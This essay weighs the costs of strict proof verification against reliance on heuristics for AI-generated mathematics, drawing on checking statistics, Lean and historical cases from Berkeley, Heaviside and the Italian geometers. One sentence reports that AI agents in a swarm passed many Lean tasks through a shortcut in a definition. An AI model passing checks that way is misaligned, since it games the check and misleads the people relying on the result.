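# How strictly to verify AI reasoning: the costs of demanding proof and of accepting heuristics

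## What it means to verify an argument, and what checking costs

To verify an argument is to find out whether its steps support its conclusion. Mathematicians do this most strictly. They distinguish a heuristic, a method or argument that often gives right answers but does not guarantee them, from a rigorous proof, which justifies every step to the standard experts accept. Research needs both, since people tend to find results by heuristics and establish them by proof. Writing a long argument used to take so much work that readers could more or less keep up. Large language models have made that harder by producing pages of plausible reasoning in minutes or hours, and someone still has to decide what to do with it.

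*Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) illustrates the decision. It studies a process that scrambles an n-dimensional object by repeated random rotations, and gives a proof that the number of rotations needed for a thorough scramble grows in proportion to n squared. The author developed the proof in a long exchange with AI systems and posted it as a "preliminary proof report", warning that nobody had yet completed an independent, line-by-line human check of every lengthy argument. Suppose another mathematician needs this result for their own theorem. Waiting for the full check could take months, which would be wasted if the proof is correct. Using the result before then risks an error cascade, in which one mistake makes later results that rely on it unsound.

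### Grades of checking

The easiest way to check a claim is to try it on cases where the answer is already known. A single failure disproves the claim, but a claim can pass many of these checks and still be false. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 it gives 1681, which is 41 × 41.

Searching for counterexamples is still very useful for the effort it takes. During the work on Kac's walk, counterexamples refuted several overly strong versions of intermediate claims. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), by the ETH Zurich mathematician Tim Gehrunger, reports the results of an AI search for counterexamples in 656 mathematical preprints from before August 2026. The search found no problems in 36% of them, errors with a simple repair in 30%, and a central claim that needed reworking in 6%. The rest had small gaps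 in wording where the intent was clear. Among 137 preprints from August and September 2026, only 1.5% had a major problem. Many of Gehrunger's colleagues say they now have a model check their drafts before posting, which may explain the drop.

Expert reading is the ordinary standard in mathematics. DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue in *The Industrialization of Noise* that a theorem earns belief only after people have read it, criticised it, generalised it and absorbed it into their own work, and that human attention is the scarce resource in this process. For example, Avigad reports in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that more than four years passed between Thomas Hales submitting his computer-aided proof about the densest packing of spheres and the referees beginning in earnest, and that the referees cautioned that they could not vouch for the code.

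Experts don't fully agree with each other either. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, built 48 olympiad solutions with planted errors and compared the marks two experts gave them on a scale of 0 to 7. The marks matched exactly 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. None of the 20 AI models they tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other.

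Checking a proof is much cheaper when a second AI model does the reading. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) paid about 16 cents per proof to have Claude Opus 4.7 grade olympiad solutions, and about a sixth of a cent to use the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, which matched human pass/fail decisions about as well. But these graders were given a correct solution to compare against, which a new result doesn't have, and Grayzel makes no claims about that case. New results also take longer to check. In *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026), which settles a question about a standard machine-learning algorithm, verification alone took twelve and a half hours of model time. Asking models to criticise the solution reduced false claims of correctness, but the models still missed some errors.

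At the top of the scale is formal proof: a proof in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. The software that does this is a proof assistant, and the one mathematicians use most is Lean. The user enters commands, Lean applies each one if the rules of logic allow it, and then it lists what remains to prove. Here is a complete example in two lines, adapted from Lean's own textbook:

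```
def Claim : Prop := 1 + 1 = 2
theorem claim_holds : Claim := rfl
```

The top line is the formal statement, which defines "Claim" without proving it. The bottom line proves it with `rfl`, short for "reflexivity", the rule that everything equals itself. This works because 1 + 1 computes to 2, so both sides are the same number. If you change the 2 to 15, Lean rejects the proof.

Lean cannot test whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. If someone defined addition to always return 0, Lean would certify that 1 + 1 = 0. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a proof that passes and uses no unproved assumptions cannot be wrong unless the checker is wrong, but it establishes only that the formal statement follows from its assumptions. In one swarm of AI agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition, so AI-written Lean code needs its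 own tests.

With a formal proof, people have much less to read, because they need to check only the formal statements and the definitions behind them, not the whole proof. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, recounts that when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, the announcement ran to four pages and the Lean archive to 17 million lines. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examined another AI laboratory release and found that the formal statements made up 0.263% of the Lean code. But those statements used 218 specially defined terms, and an expert has to compare each with its standard meaning. By the laboratory's own records, no human expert had done so.

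Formalisation, the translation of ordinary mathematics into this form, takes a lot of work because even careful written proofs leave out large amounts of logical detail that a formal version has to spell out (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026, *Thinking Machines*). Volunteers worked at weekends on a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, but finishing it took a workshop of eight hours a day for five days (Simons Foundation, *From Trust to Verification*). AI is quickly reducing the work involved, and some 2026 results were formalised in Lean within hours or days. But Lean will also certify trivial statements such as 17 + 18 = 35, so whether a theorem is worth having is a separate judgement.

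A proof may not always deserve a higher grade than other kinds of evidence. Hamami (2020), in *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics*, examines an objection he calls the reliability argument. According to this argument, people are fallible, so the proofs they write and check have an error rate like any other method, and a proof might be no more reliable than good non-deductive evidence. For example, a randomised test for whether a large number is prime can have a smaller chance of error than a tired referee checking a proof. The objection is strongest against long proofs with few readers, and AI now produces many of these.

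### Two ways for a standard to fail

A standard of checking can accept what is false, or it can reject what is true or useful. Tightening it usually trades one mistake for the other. Grayzel's experiment makes the exchange rate visible. Three cheap models graded 1,000 olympiad solutions, of which human experts had passed 341. Grayzel's precision and recall figures work out to roughly these counts:

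| Rule for passing a proof | Bad proofs accepted | Good proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 183 | 16 |
| Majority of the three models | 107 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 63 | 64 |
| All three models must agree | 45 | 76 |

The best row depends on the purpose. Someone collecting promising ideas for a human to read would choose the majority vote, while someone about to rely on the proofs would want unanimity. Even when unanimity is required, human experts had judged about one in seven of the accepted proofs to be failing.

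False rejections are also more common for some kinds of valid proof than for others. *QEDBENCH* (2026), which tested AI graders on university-level proofs, found them far too generous in combinatorics but harsh on valid contour integrals that skipped steps any specialist would take for granted. *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026) found that an AI grader sometimes marked students down because their approach differed from the instructor's. This is a more serious problem in research than in homework, because an unfamiliar approach may be the most valuable thing in a paper.

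An argument can be wrong and still useful. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, give the example of Henri Poincaré, whose 1895 founding paper on algebraic topology was full of errors. He wrongly asserted that any three-dimensional space matching the sphere on a certain algebraic count of holes must be the sphere. Working out why this was false led him to a counterexample and then to the Poincaré conjecture, which drove a century of research. Weatherall and Wolfson accept that an incorrect proof justifies nothing by itself and that mathematicians need correct proofs in the end, but they deny that all the value comes from the finished, correct product.

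### Three stages of checking

Poincaré's case suggests that *when* a claim must pass a check matters as much as how strict the check is. The three natural times to require one are while someone is still exploring, before they announce a result, and before others build on it.

The proof about Kac's walk was held to a different standard at each stage. While exploring, the author let the AI systems propose shortcuts freely, then looked for flaws in them, treating agreement among AI agents as a reason to check further and never as a proof. When the proof was announced, its status had to be labelled honestly. It still needs a full human reading, which matters most to anyone who wants to rely on the theorem.

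A rule that is harmless when applied before people reuse a result can do a great deal of harm while researchers are still exploring. Requiring a formal proof before other people build on a theorem causes some delay, but requiring one before a researcher may write down a conjecture would have stopped Poincaré from the start. The opposite mistake is to reuse results that have been checked only as loosely as exploration allows. DeMillo and Lipton accuse OpenAI of something close to this over its mass release of AI-written papers in October 2026. They insist that posting a result is different from submitting it to the community that vets it.

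Some recent proposals try to match the method of checking to the stage of review. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a filter used just before solutions reach scarce experts. One component flags possible errors and another tests whether each is real, so that the filter removes bad solutions without losing many good ones. Keeping good solutions is the right priority at this stage, since one that the filter rejects may never get a second look. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes a public space where mathematicians can examine, correct and eventually validate AI-generated results, because he doubts that journals can do this. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) treats confidence as accumulating through formal checking, human reconstruction, independent reuse and public correction.

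### How errors compound

The case for strictness before reuse rests on simple arithmetic. Suppose each step of an argument has probability p of being wrong, independently of the others. Then a chain of n steps is sound with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, the chain is sound about 37% of the time. If a check catches nine errors in ten and somebody correctly repairs whatever it catches, the error rate per step falls to 0.1% and the chain is sound about 90% of the time. The check also raises the length at which a chain becomes more likely broken than sound from 69 steps to around 700.

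The formula doesn't account for false alarms. If the check also flags 5% of the sound steps, someone working through the hundred-step chain will investigate about five false alarms for every real error caught.

*Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) traces the worry back to David Hume. Taken at face value, it would imply that very long arguments are unreliable, but mathematicians do complete them, and their results mostly hold up. *Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2019) looks for an explanation in the habits of mathematical practice. The model leaves out at least three things.

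Errors are not independent. If mistakes cluster in a few bad arguments, more chains are sound than the formula predicts. If the checker shares the author's blind spots, the 90% is too optimistic. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) gives decent evidence of shared blind spots. Human annotators re-marked proofs that AI graders had already voted on eight times, and found a substantive error in 7.5% of those that passed all eight votes. Weighted by how common each vote count was, flawed proofs that passed all eight votes outnumbered flawed proofs that passed seven. Independent graders would almost never produce that pattern unless each missed nearly nine flaws in ten.

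The formula gives the chance that the argument is sound, but a claim can be true even if the argument for it is flawed. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* notes that flawed proofs of true claims seem much more common than proofs of false ones, and Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, describes several flawed proofs that mathematicians repaired because the overall plan was robust. If half of all flawed arguments still had true conclusions, the chain with a 37% chance of being sound would reach a true conclusion about 68% of the time.

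The possibility of a flawed argument matters especially when the argument concludes that something is extremely unlikely. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) considers a safety report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. That number holds only if the report's argument is correct, and allowing for a possible flaw could raise the estimate to one in a million.

Separate lines of evidence can support the same claim. A single chain of 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, fails 63% of the time. If those steps instead form two independent 50-step arguments for the same conclusion, both arguments fail only about 16% of the time. Viteri and DeDeo examined 48 proofs written for the proof assistant Coq and four human texts, including Euclid's *Geometry* and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and found that real proofs look much more like networks than chains. In their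 model of how people form beliefs, a reader who errs on 1% of steps could still end up more than 90% confident in the final theorem for nearly every one of these proofs. But the model describes only how confident the reader becomes, and it applies to false beliefs as well as true ones.

The same networks show where a mistake would do the most damage. Most claims support very little, while a small fraction have hundreds of times the average influence. Checking one of these before others build on it is a far better use of an hour than checking a claim that nothing else uses.

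## Calculus and Heaviside's operators: right answers before there were proofs

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz invented calculus in the seventeenth century, and it quickly won enthusiastic users, as Katz (2021) recounts in *A two-track tour of Cauchy's Cours*. But nobody could say exactly what its basic quantities were until the nineteenth century. This was less odd then than it sounds now, because for much of history mathematicians concentrated on calculating and solving problems and gave less attention to rigour, as Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* points out.

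### Berkeley's objection

Calculus finds rates of change, such as how steeply the curve y = x² rises at a given point. If x increases by a small amount o, y increases by (x + o)² − x², which is 2xo + o². Dividing by o gives 2x + o, and then setting o to zero gives the slope, 2x.

The answer is right, but the philosopher George Berkeley objected to the reasoning in *The Analyst* (1734). He argued that the division makes sense only if o is not zero, and that setting o to zero withdraws that assumption, so anything derived from it should be discarded too. One of his headings reads: "An Hypothesis being destroyed, no consequence of such Hypothesis to be retained."

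Berkeley objected to the logic of calculus but accepted that its conclusions were often true. He therefore had to explain how bad reasoning kept producing right answers, and *The Analyst* suggests that "one Error is redressed by another". On the curve y = x², a small step dx makes the curve rise by 2x·dx + dx². Leibniz's followers treated that short piece of curve as part of the tangent, the straight line touching the curve at x, which overstates the tangent's rise by dx². They then dropped dx² as negligible, which removes exactly the same amount. The cancellation explains why the answer is right here, but it doesn't guarantee that the errors will cancel in the next problem.

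Users of calculus had a better reason to trust it because they could check many of its answers. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut and two colleagues used it to calculate how much Jupiter and Saturn would delay Halley's comet, and their date for its closest approach to the Sun was right to within about a month. In the 1730s Leonhard Euler found that 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … equals π²/6 by treating the sine function as if it were a polynomial with infinitely many factors. He couldn't yet justify that step, but he could add up the series numerically and see that the digits agreed.

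The Mathematical Association of America credits Berkeley's arguments with helping to prompt Colin Maclaurin and others to work on firmer foundations for calculus. The repair that lasted was the idea of a limit, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy made central to his 1821 textbook *Cours d'Analyse* and later mathematicians made precise. The slope is 2x because 2x + o gets as close to 2x as anyone could ask once o is small enough, and o never has to equal zero. If mathematicians had waited for this repair before using calculus, they would have lost most of the physics of the eighteenth century.

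### A false theorem in a rigorous textbook

The young Norwegian mathematician Niels Abel recommended Cauchy's book to anyone who loved rigour. He also found an exception to one of its theorems.

The theorem concerns infinite sums of functions. A function is continuous if its graph has no jumps, and a series converges if its running total settles on a definite value as more terms come in. Cauchy claimed that if every term of a convergent series is continuous, the sum is continuous too. In 1826 Abel pointed to this Fourier series, a sum of waves of the kind that Joseph Fourier had used to study heat:

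sin x − ½ sin 2x + ⅓ sin 3x − …

For x between −π and π the sum is x/2, so it approaches π/2, or about 1.57, as x approaches π from below. At x = π every term is zero, so the sum is 0. Just past π it is close to −1.57. The sum therefore jumps at π, even though every term is a smooth wave and the series converges everywhere.

Cauchy's argument split the series into its first n terms and a remainder. A small change in x changes the first n terms only slightly, and the remainder is tiny if n is large enough, so the total should also change only slightly. But how large n must be can depend on x. nLab's *Cauchy sum theorem* restates the false claim for sequences of functions, which makes this easier to see. For x from 0 to 1, the powers x, x², x³ and so on shrink towards 0 when x is below 1 but stay at 1 when x = 1, so the limit has a jump. To get within 0.1 of the limit, you need the 22nd power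 at x = 0.9, the 230th at x = 0.99 and the 2,302nd at x = 0.999, and no single power works for every x below 1.

The missing condition is uniform convergence, which means that for any required accuracy, one value of n must work for all x at once. With it, Cauchy's argument succeeds. Ortega Ríos, in *Niels Abel estudia el curso de Análisis del Profesor Cauchy*, connects the idea's origin with Abel's reading of the book. Karl Weierstrass was working with it by 1841, and Cauchy published a revised theorem in 1853, 32 years after the original.

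Scholars still dispute whether Cauchy made a mistake. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that Cauchy conceived of the number line differently, so that his "convergence everywhere" was closer to uniform convergence and the theorem he intended was true. Katz compares two readings of Cauchy's infinitesimals that bear on this question. Even if Lakatos was right, the word "convergent" was imprecise enough that a mathematician as good as Abel read the theorem as a false claim.

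The error did limited damage. Cauchy had relied on the theorem in his proof of the binomial theorem for general exponents, but the result survived because Abel's 1826 paper supplied a sounder argument. The counterexample was a Fourier series. Mathematicians were using such series well before anyone had proved them valid, and a stricter rule about using them might have delayed the counterexample's discovery.

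### Treating d/dt as a number

By the 1890s many mathematicians had learned the lesson and were wary of loose arguments about infinite series, but Oliver Heaviside was not. He was a self-taught English physicist who had left school at 16, worked as a telegraph operator and then spent decades studying how signals travel along cables. He wrote p for d/dt, the instruction to take a rate of change with respect to time, and did algebra with p as if it were a number.

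A simple circuit shows the method. Connect a battery of voltage E to a resistance R and a coil of inductance L, with no current flowing at first. If I is the current and I′ its rate of change, then from the moment the switch closes

L I′ + R I = E

Heaviside replaced I′ by pI, which makes the left side (Lp + R)I, and divided:

I = E/(Lp + R)

He then expanded the fraction with the ordinary rule 1/(1 + x) = 1 − x + x² − …, taking x to be R/(Lp):

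I = (E/R) × [(R/L)(1/p) − (R/L)²(1/p²) + (R/L)³(1/p³) − …]

If p means "differentiate", 1/p should mean "integrate from time zero". Integrating the constant 1 gives t, integrating again gives t²/2, and n integrations give tⁿ/n!, where n! is 1 × 2 × … × n. Putting tⁿ/n! in place of each 1/pⁿ gives

I = (E/R) × [Rt/L − (Rt/L)²/2! + (Rt/L)³/3! − …] = (E/R)(1 − e^(−Rt/L))

This answer is correct. With 10 volts, 5 ohms and 1 henry, the current after 0.2 seconds is 1.264 amperes, and the first four terms of the series give 1.25.

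The derivation doesn't explain why we can divide by an instruction to differentiate, or apply a rule for numbers to it. These rules sometimes fail. Differentiating the constant 3 and then integrating from zero gives 0, while integrating first and then differentiating gives 3, so p and 1/p cancel in both orders only for functions that start at zero. The formula above would be wrong if a current were already flowing when the switch closed. Dead Reckonings' *Heaviside’s Operator Calculus* (2007) explains that Heaviside mostly studied voltages switched on at time zero, which helped him avoid these errors.

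Heaviside took bigger risks with problems about very long cables. These produced the square root of p, his differentiation operator, and half a differentiation has no obvious meaning. He found a cable problem that others had already solved by Fourier's methods, compared the known answer with his own expression, and concluded that √p acting on a voltage switched on at time zero must give 1/√(πt). He then declared this true in general, and only later derived it directly.

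Divergent series, whose running totals never settle down, were the most provocative part. Dead Reckonings gives an example from the current entering a transmission line. At one moment, apart from a factor in front, the series runs

1 + 0.0625 + 0.0176 + 0.0092 + 0.0070 + 0.0071 + 0.0089 + …

The terms shrink and then grow without limit, and the fourteenth is already above 2. Heaviside stopped at the smallest term, 0.0070, which gives 1.096. The true value is 1.094, and the approximation improves at later times. A convergent series for the same quantity exists, but at late times it needs many more terms. In 1886, Henri Poincaré and Thomas Stieltjes had published rigorous accounts of how such series can give good approximations, so part of the theory Heaviside needed was already in print.

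### What the Royal Society rejected

Heaviside became a Fellow of the Royal Society in 1891. The Society then printed almost anything a Fellow sent to its *Proceedings*, the historian Bruce Hunt explains in Physics Today (2012), and the first two parts of Heaviside's paper on operators appeared there in 1893. The Society's record of *On operations in physical mathematics. Part 2* shows that it arrived on 8 June and was read at a meeting a week later. Pure mathematicians then complained about his handling of divergent series. When he sent a third part, the Society gave it to a referee.

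The referee, the mathematician William Burnside, criticised the paper's mathematical method in a nine-page report of 1894 and recommended against publication. He also wanted Heaviside to remove a jibe at "Quaternian professors", supporters of a rival notation for vectors. Heaviside had heard that the committee had not read the paper, because of an oversight, and that he should withdraw it. On 5 September 1894 he wrote to the Society that he could not for a moment accept that it wasn't worth printing, and that he would rather publish elsewhere if the decision stood.

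Mathematicians in Britain and France knew the operational calculus before Heaviside was born. In *Heaviside and the Operational Calculus* (1952), J. L. B. Cooper calls the common story, that mathematicians refused a new calculus because it lacked proofs, seriously incorrect. Cooper maintains that the rejection had nothing to do with symbolic methods. This is broadly consistent with Hunt's account, which attributes the objection to divergent series, and the Society had already printed two papers full of operators.

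The Society had also been more lenient earlier. In 1891 the physicist J. J. Thomson refereed a previous Heaviside paper, on electromagnetism, for another of the Society's journals. He found parts of it "quite unintelligible" but recommended it anyway because what he could follow was "sound and suggestive". The paper appeared in 1892.

The rejection hardly interrupted Heaviside's publishing. The *Electrician*, a weekly trade journal, had published him for years, and on 23 November 1894, eleven weeks after his letter, it printed his complaint about the rejection of honest work by judges with different habits of thought. According to the contents pages of the second volume of *Electromagnetic Theory* (1899), which collects these articles, he was applying operators to cables by January 1895 and defending divergent formulas by March 1896. His research on generalised differentiation and divergent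 series took longer, appearing in condensed form between spring 1898 and January 1899, some four years after the rejection. In the preface, he warns readers that "there is no pretence of logical rigour" and that "persons who ought to be good judges" had rejected much of the material.

### Why the answers held up

Heaviside's best-known defence of his unrigorous methods was to ask whether he should refuse his dinner because he didn't fully understand digestion. In the next sentence, which matters more, he allowed a physicist to use such methods only after satisfying himself by tests that the results were accurate. He compared research to exploring a jungle, where looking for the most logical route would be absurd. "You have first to find out what there is to find out", he wrote, and better roads can come later.

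Heaviside checked his steps with exhausting numerical calculations and substituted his solutions back into the original equations. For the circuit above, the substitution takes one line: L I′ is E e^(−Rt/L), R I is E − E e^(−Rt/L), and they add up to E. Lindell notes that Heaviside also checked his solutions by other analytical means, in *Heaviside Operational Rules Applicable to Electromagnetic Problems* (2000), which collects valid rules for the operators.

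McCullough-Benner (2022), in *Applying Unrigorous Mathematics*, adds that Heaviside restricted his rules case by case, often asking what an expression meant for the actual circuit before deciding whether a step was allowed. McCullough-Benner knows of no credible challenge to his physical results. His purely mathematical results were less reliable, because he rarely worked out when a rule held.

### The repair

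Those conditions took decades to work out. In 1916 the Cambridge mathematician Thomas Bromwich expressed Heaviside's solutions as integrals over complex numbers, which he could justify by established theorems. The German engineer K. W. Wagner did similar work at about the same time. *Notes on the Heaviside Operational Calculus*, a 1930 Bell Labs paper, judged that the research since then had put the calculus on a "quite secure and logical foundation". But it still listed asymptotic solutions, which include Heaviside's divergent series, among the topics that needed clearer treatment.

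The version that engineers now learn uses the Laplace transform, which turns a function of time into a function of an ordinary number s:

F(s) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−st) I(t) dt

Integration by parts shows that the transform of I′ is sF(s) − I(0), where I(0) is the starting current. The circuit equation becomes

L[sF(s) − I(0)] + R F(s) = E/s

When I(0) = 0, this gives F(s) = (1/s) × E/(Ls + R). The second factor is Heaviside's fraction with s in place of p, and dividing by Ls + R is now legitimate because it is a number. The factor 1/s comes from the battery's constant voltage. The transform of tⁿ/n! is 1/sⁿ⁺¹, which justifies his replacement rule. The equation also accounts for the initial current, which Heaviside had left out. If a current is already flowing, it adds I(0)e^(−Rt/L) to the answer.

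Jan Mikusiński gave operational calculus an algebraic form in 1953, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Operational calculus*. He built "fractions" from functions much as ordinary fractions are built from whole numbers, which made dividing by p as legitimate as writing 2/3.

Heaviside had also differentiated the step function, which is 0 before the switch closes and 1 afterwards. The result should be an impulse that is zero except at one instant and yet has a total area of 1. No ordinary function has both properties. In the 1940s Laurent Schwartz, partly inspired by problems in the operational calculus, solved this with objects he called distributions. He defined a distribution by the number it produces when combined with any smooth test function φ that vanishes outside some bounded interval. The derivative of a distribution is, by definition, minus the result of applying that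 distribution to φ′. For the step function this gives

−∫₀^∞ φ′(t) dt = φ(0)

So the derivative of the step is the rule that gives the value of φ at time zero, as an impulse should. Physicists had meanwhile been using the same impulse under the name "Dirac delta function". Hunt thinks Heaviside probably influenced Paul Dirac, who learned operator methods while training as an electrical engineer.

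### Was strictness costly here?

The rejection delayed some of Heaviside's work by about four years and left him feeling insulted. It probably did little to delay the later rigorous justification of his methods.

Any mathematician could already read Parts I and II in the *Proceedings*, but Bromwich's work came 23 years after they were published. A third part in the same style would probably not have shortened that gap.

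Engineers could use Heaviside's results without the Society's approval, because he could publish in the *Electrician* and anyone could compare a predicted current with a measured one. A different obstruction in his career, unrelated to proof, looks more damaging. In 1887 William Preece, who led the Post Office's telegraph engineers, blocked a paper by Heaviside and his brother Arthur which argued that adding inductance to telephone lines would make speech clearer. Preece believed inductance was harmful. Telephone companies later used the idea very successfully, and AT&T paid $500,000 for another inventor's patent on it.

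Burnside also had a reasonable case. Experiment can confirm the current in a particular cable, but it can't establish a general rule for manipulating divergent series, and the third part of Heaviside's paper dealt with such rules. Heaviside knew from long practice when to distrust his rules, but a reader who learned them from the paper would not, and would have gone wrong on problems that began with current already flowing. Physicists' later predictions in pure geometry raised the same difficulty, with nothing physical to measure.

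Still, the Society would have done better to print the paper with the warning that Heaviside later put in his own preface than to reject it. Mathematicians would then have known that the rules needed proofs, and engineers would have known that they needed to test each answer.

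## Italian algebraic geometry: a school whose errors had to be repaired

Algebraic geometry studies shapes given by polynomial equations, such as the circle x² + y² = 1, which is a curve, and the sphere x² + y² + z² = 1, which is a surface. In the decades around 1900, an Italian school led by Guido Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi built much of the theory of algebraic surfaces. They allowed the coordinates to be complex numbers, which makes the theorems simpler but gives a surface four real dimensions, so nobody can picture one directly. The Italians could test their formulas only on more surfaces, whereas engineers could test Heaviside's by measuring a current.

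### Looking first and proving later

In 1928 Castelnuovo described how he and his colleagues had worked. They imagined a large number of surfaces and sorted them into two display cases. One held the regular surfaces, which behaved much like curves, and the other held the irregular ones, which produced exceptions of all kinds. They guessed properties that ought to hold for both kinds, tested these guesses on new surfaces, and looked for a logical justification last.

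The Italian geometers often argued from a "general" case. For example, to count the points where two conics (curves such as ellipses and parabolas) meet, one can gradually change each conic into a pair of straight lines. Each line in one pair crosses each line in the other once, giving four crossings. If the number of shared points never changes along the way, any two conics meet in four points. This is right for most conics, if complex points and points at infinity are included. But if the two pairs share a line, they meet in infinitely many points, and if the conics touch, some of the four points merge. A proof has to specify which positions count as general and how to count merged points.

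Castelnuovo used an unproved principle of this kind in 1889 and told his readers it was unproved, because he thought such attempts helped science if the author stated what he had assumed and what he had proved. He later wrote that Felix Klein justified the principle by topology in 1892 and that Severi proved it algebraically in 1921.

Enriques trusted his intuition much further. De Toffoli and Fontanari (2022), in *Objectivity and Rigor in Classical Italian Algebraic Geometry*, retell a story from his collaborator Fabio Conforto. The two had failed to prove a statement, and on a walk Conforto admitted that he couldn't see why it was true. Enriques pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and said it was as if Conforto couldn't see the dog. They put the statement in their book anyway, and in 1947 Conforto thought it might still lack a satisfactory proof.

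### The classification of surfaces

The school's greatest success was classifying algebraic surfaces. Curves are classified mainly by their genus, which is the number of handles a curve has when you view it as a real surface. A sphere has genus 0 and a doughnut has genus 1.

Describing a surface takes several numbers. The geometric genus, p_g, is the number of independent 2-forms on the surface. A 2-form assigns a kind of signed area to every small patch without becoming infinite. The arithmetic genus, p_a, is easier to calculate and is never larger than p_g. The difference, q = p_g − p_a, is called the irregularity, and the regular surfaces in Castelnuovo's first display case are those with q = 0.

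Castelnuovo and Enriques found that surfaces fall into four broad classes, which mathematicians now distinguish by how fast the number of certain related forms grows. According to Wikipedia's *Italian school of algebraic geometry*, Kunihiko Kodaira, and Igor Shafarevich with his students, rewrote this classification with modern proofs in the 1960s and extended it to all compact complex surfaces, including some that no polynomial equations describe. The Italians had the main outline by about 1914, so mathematicians could use it for half a century before the rewriting.

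### The completeness theorem: true, but hard to prove

A curve on a surface can often move. If f is a ratio of two polynomials, the curve f = t moves as t changes, and geometers call its positions linearly equivalent. Some curves can also move to positions that are not linearly equivalent. For example, take a doughnut-shaped curve E and attach a line to each of its points. The line can slide all the way round E, but no two of its positions are linearly equivalent. This surface has p_g = 0 and p_a = −1, so q = p_g − p_a = 1, and the line's position on E is the one extra parameter of motion beyond linear equivalence. According to the Fundamental Theorem of Algebraic Surfaces, the number of extra parameters equals q on every surface.

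Enriques published a proof in 1904 and Severi published another in 1905. Enriques considered displacements of a curve so small that their squares count as zero. *Intuition and Rigor and Enriques's Quest* (Mumford, 2011) confirms that Enriques constructed the right number of them. But he hadn't shown that each one extends to an actual motion of the curve. Geometers called this unproved claim the completeness of the characteristic system.

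Enriques later used surfaces that touch along a line to explain the danger of neglecting higher-order terms. The plane z = 0 and the surface z = y² touch along the x-axis and meet nowhere else. At a small distance y = ε from the axis, the surfaces are ε² apart. To first order that gap is zero, so it seems possible to move off the axis while staying on both surfaces. Leibniz's followers had dropped dx² and still got the right slope, but dropping ε² here gives a motion that is impossible, because the surfaces meet only on the axis.

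*Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) recounts that other geometers accepted the 1904 and 1905 proofs for about fifteen years, until Severi himself pointed out the flaw in 1921. Henri Poincaré had already proved the theorem in 1910 using integrals. Castelnuovo later wrote that fundamental research had relied on Enriques's 1904 result. For six years, that research relied on a true result that had no valid proof.

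Enriques and Severi still wanted a proof by their own geometric methods, but neither ever found one. Severi's former student Beniamino Segre published an attempt in 1938 that nobody could repair. In 1942 Enriques and Severi published rival proofs, and both were wrong. Severi announced another in 1947, but the version he published in 1958 relied on a principle whose only support was that it seemed natural to him. In a 1966 book, the geometer David Mumford called the affair an "endless and depressing controversy".

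Enriques had come closest, with an idea he published in 1936. He proposed to repeat a first step many times to build up longer ones. Mumford shows how to make this precise. Let t₁ and t₂ be steps so small that t₁² = 0 and t₂² = 0, and add them to get s = t₁ + t₂. Then

s² = t₁² + 2t₁t₂ + t₂² = 2t₁t₂

which is not zero, although s³ is. Two first-order steps therefore make a second-order step, and n of them make a step of order n. A curve that can take steps of every order belongs to a real moving family.

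The calculation also depends on a hidden assumption about the number system. If 2 = 0, as in arithmetic with only "even" and "odd", s² is zero and the extra step disappears. The Fundamental Theorem fails for some surfaces over number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. Enriques's intuition was right for ordinary numbers, but he never knew that it depended on them.

Enriques lacked a definition of an infinitesimal step. Alexander Grothendieck supplied one around 1960 with his theory of schemes, which describes a shape by the functions on it. On a point with a first-order step attached, the functions are the expressions a + bt, with t² = 0. Grothendieck and Mumford used such objects to prove the theorem algebraically, more than half a century after Enriques's first attempt. A related theorem about surfaces, which Castelnuovo discussed in letters to Severi and Segre, had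 no algebraic proof until the 1980s (Ciliberto and Fontanari, *Two Letters by Guido Castelnuovo*, 2022).

### Severi's theory of points on surfaces: false

Severi also wrote a long series of papers about finite collections of points on a surface, which geometers call zero-cycles. Roughly, two collections are equivalent if one can move into the other through a family parametrized by a line, possibly after you add the same extra points to both. On a curve of genus g, g parameters are enough to distinguish inequivalent collections of the same size, however many points they contain. Severi considered it almost evident that finitely many parameters would also be enough on any surface.

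Mumford (1969), in *Rational equivalence of 0-cycles on surfaces*, a paper he submitted in November 1968, proved that this is false for every surface with p_g greater than 0. His argument compares dimensions:

1. A collection of n points on a surface has 2n degrees of freedom, two for each point.
2. Because p_g is positive, the surface has a 2-form. Adding up its values at the n points gives a 2-form on the space of collections.
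3. This new 2-form is zero along any family of equivalent collections.
4. At a typical collection, a form of this kind can be zero only along families of dimension n or less.
5. So equivalence uses up at most n of the 2n degrees of freedom, and at least n parameters remain. Since n can be as large as you like, no finite number of parameters is enough for every n.

Mumford credited the method to Severi, whose work on 2-forms supplied the third step, and remarked that here "the technique of the Italians was superior to their vaunted intuition". Severi had most of what he needed to discover that his assumption was wrong, but he didn't use it to check.

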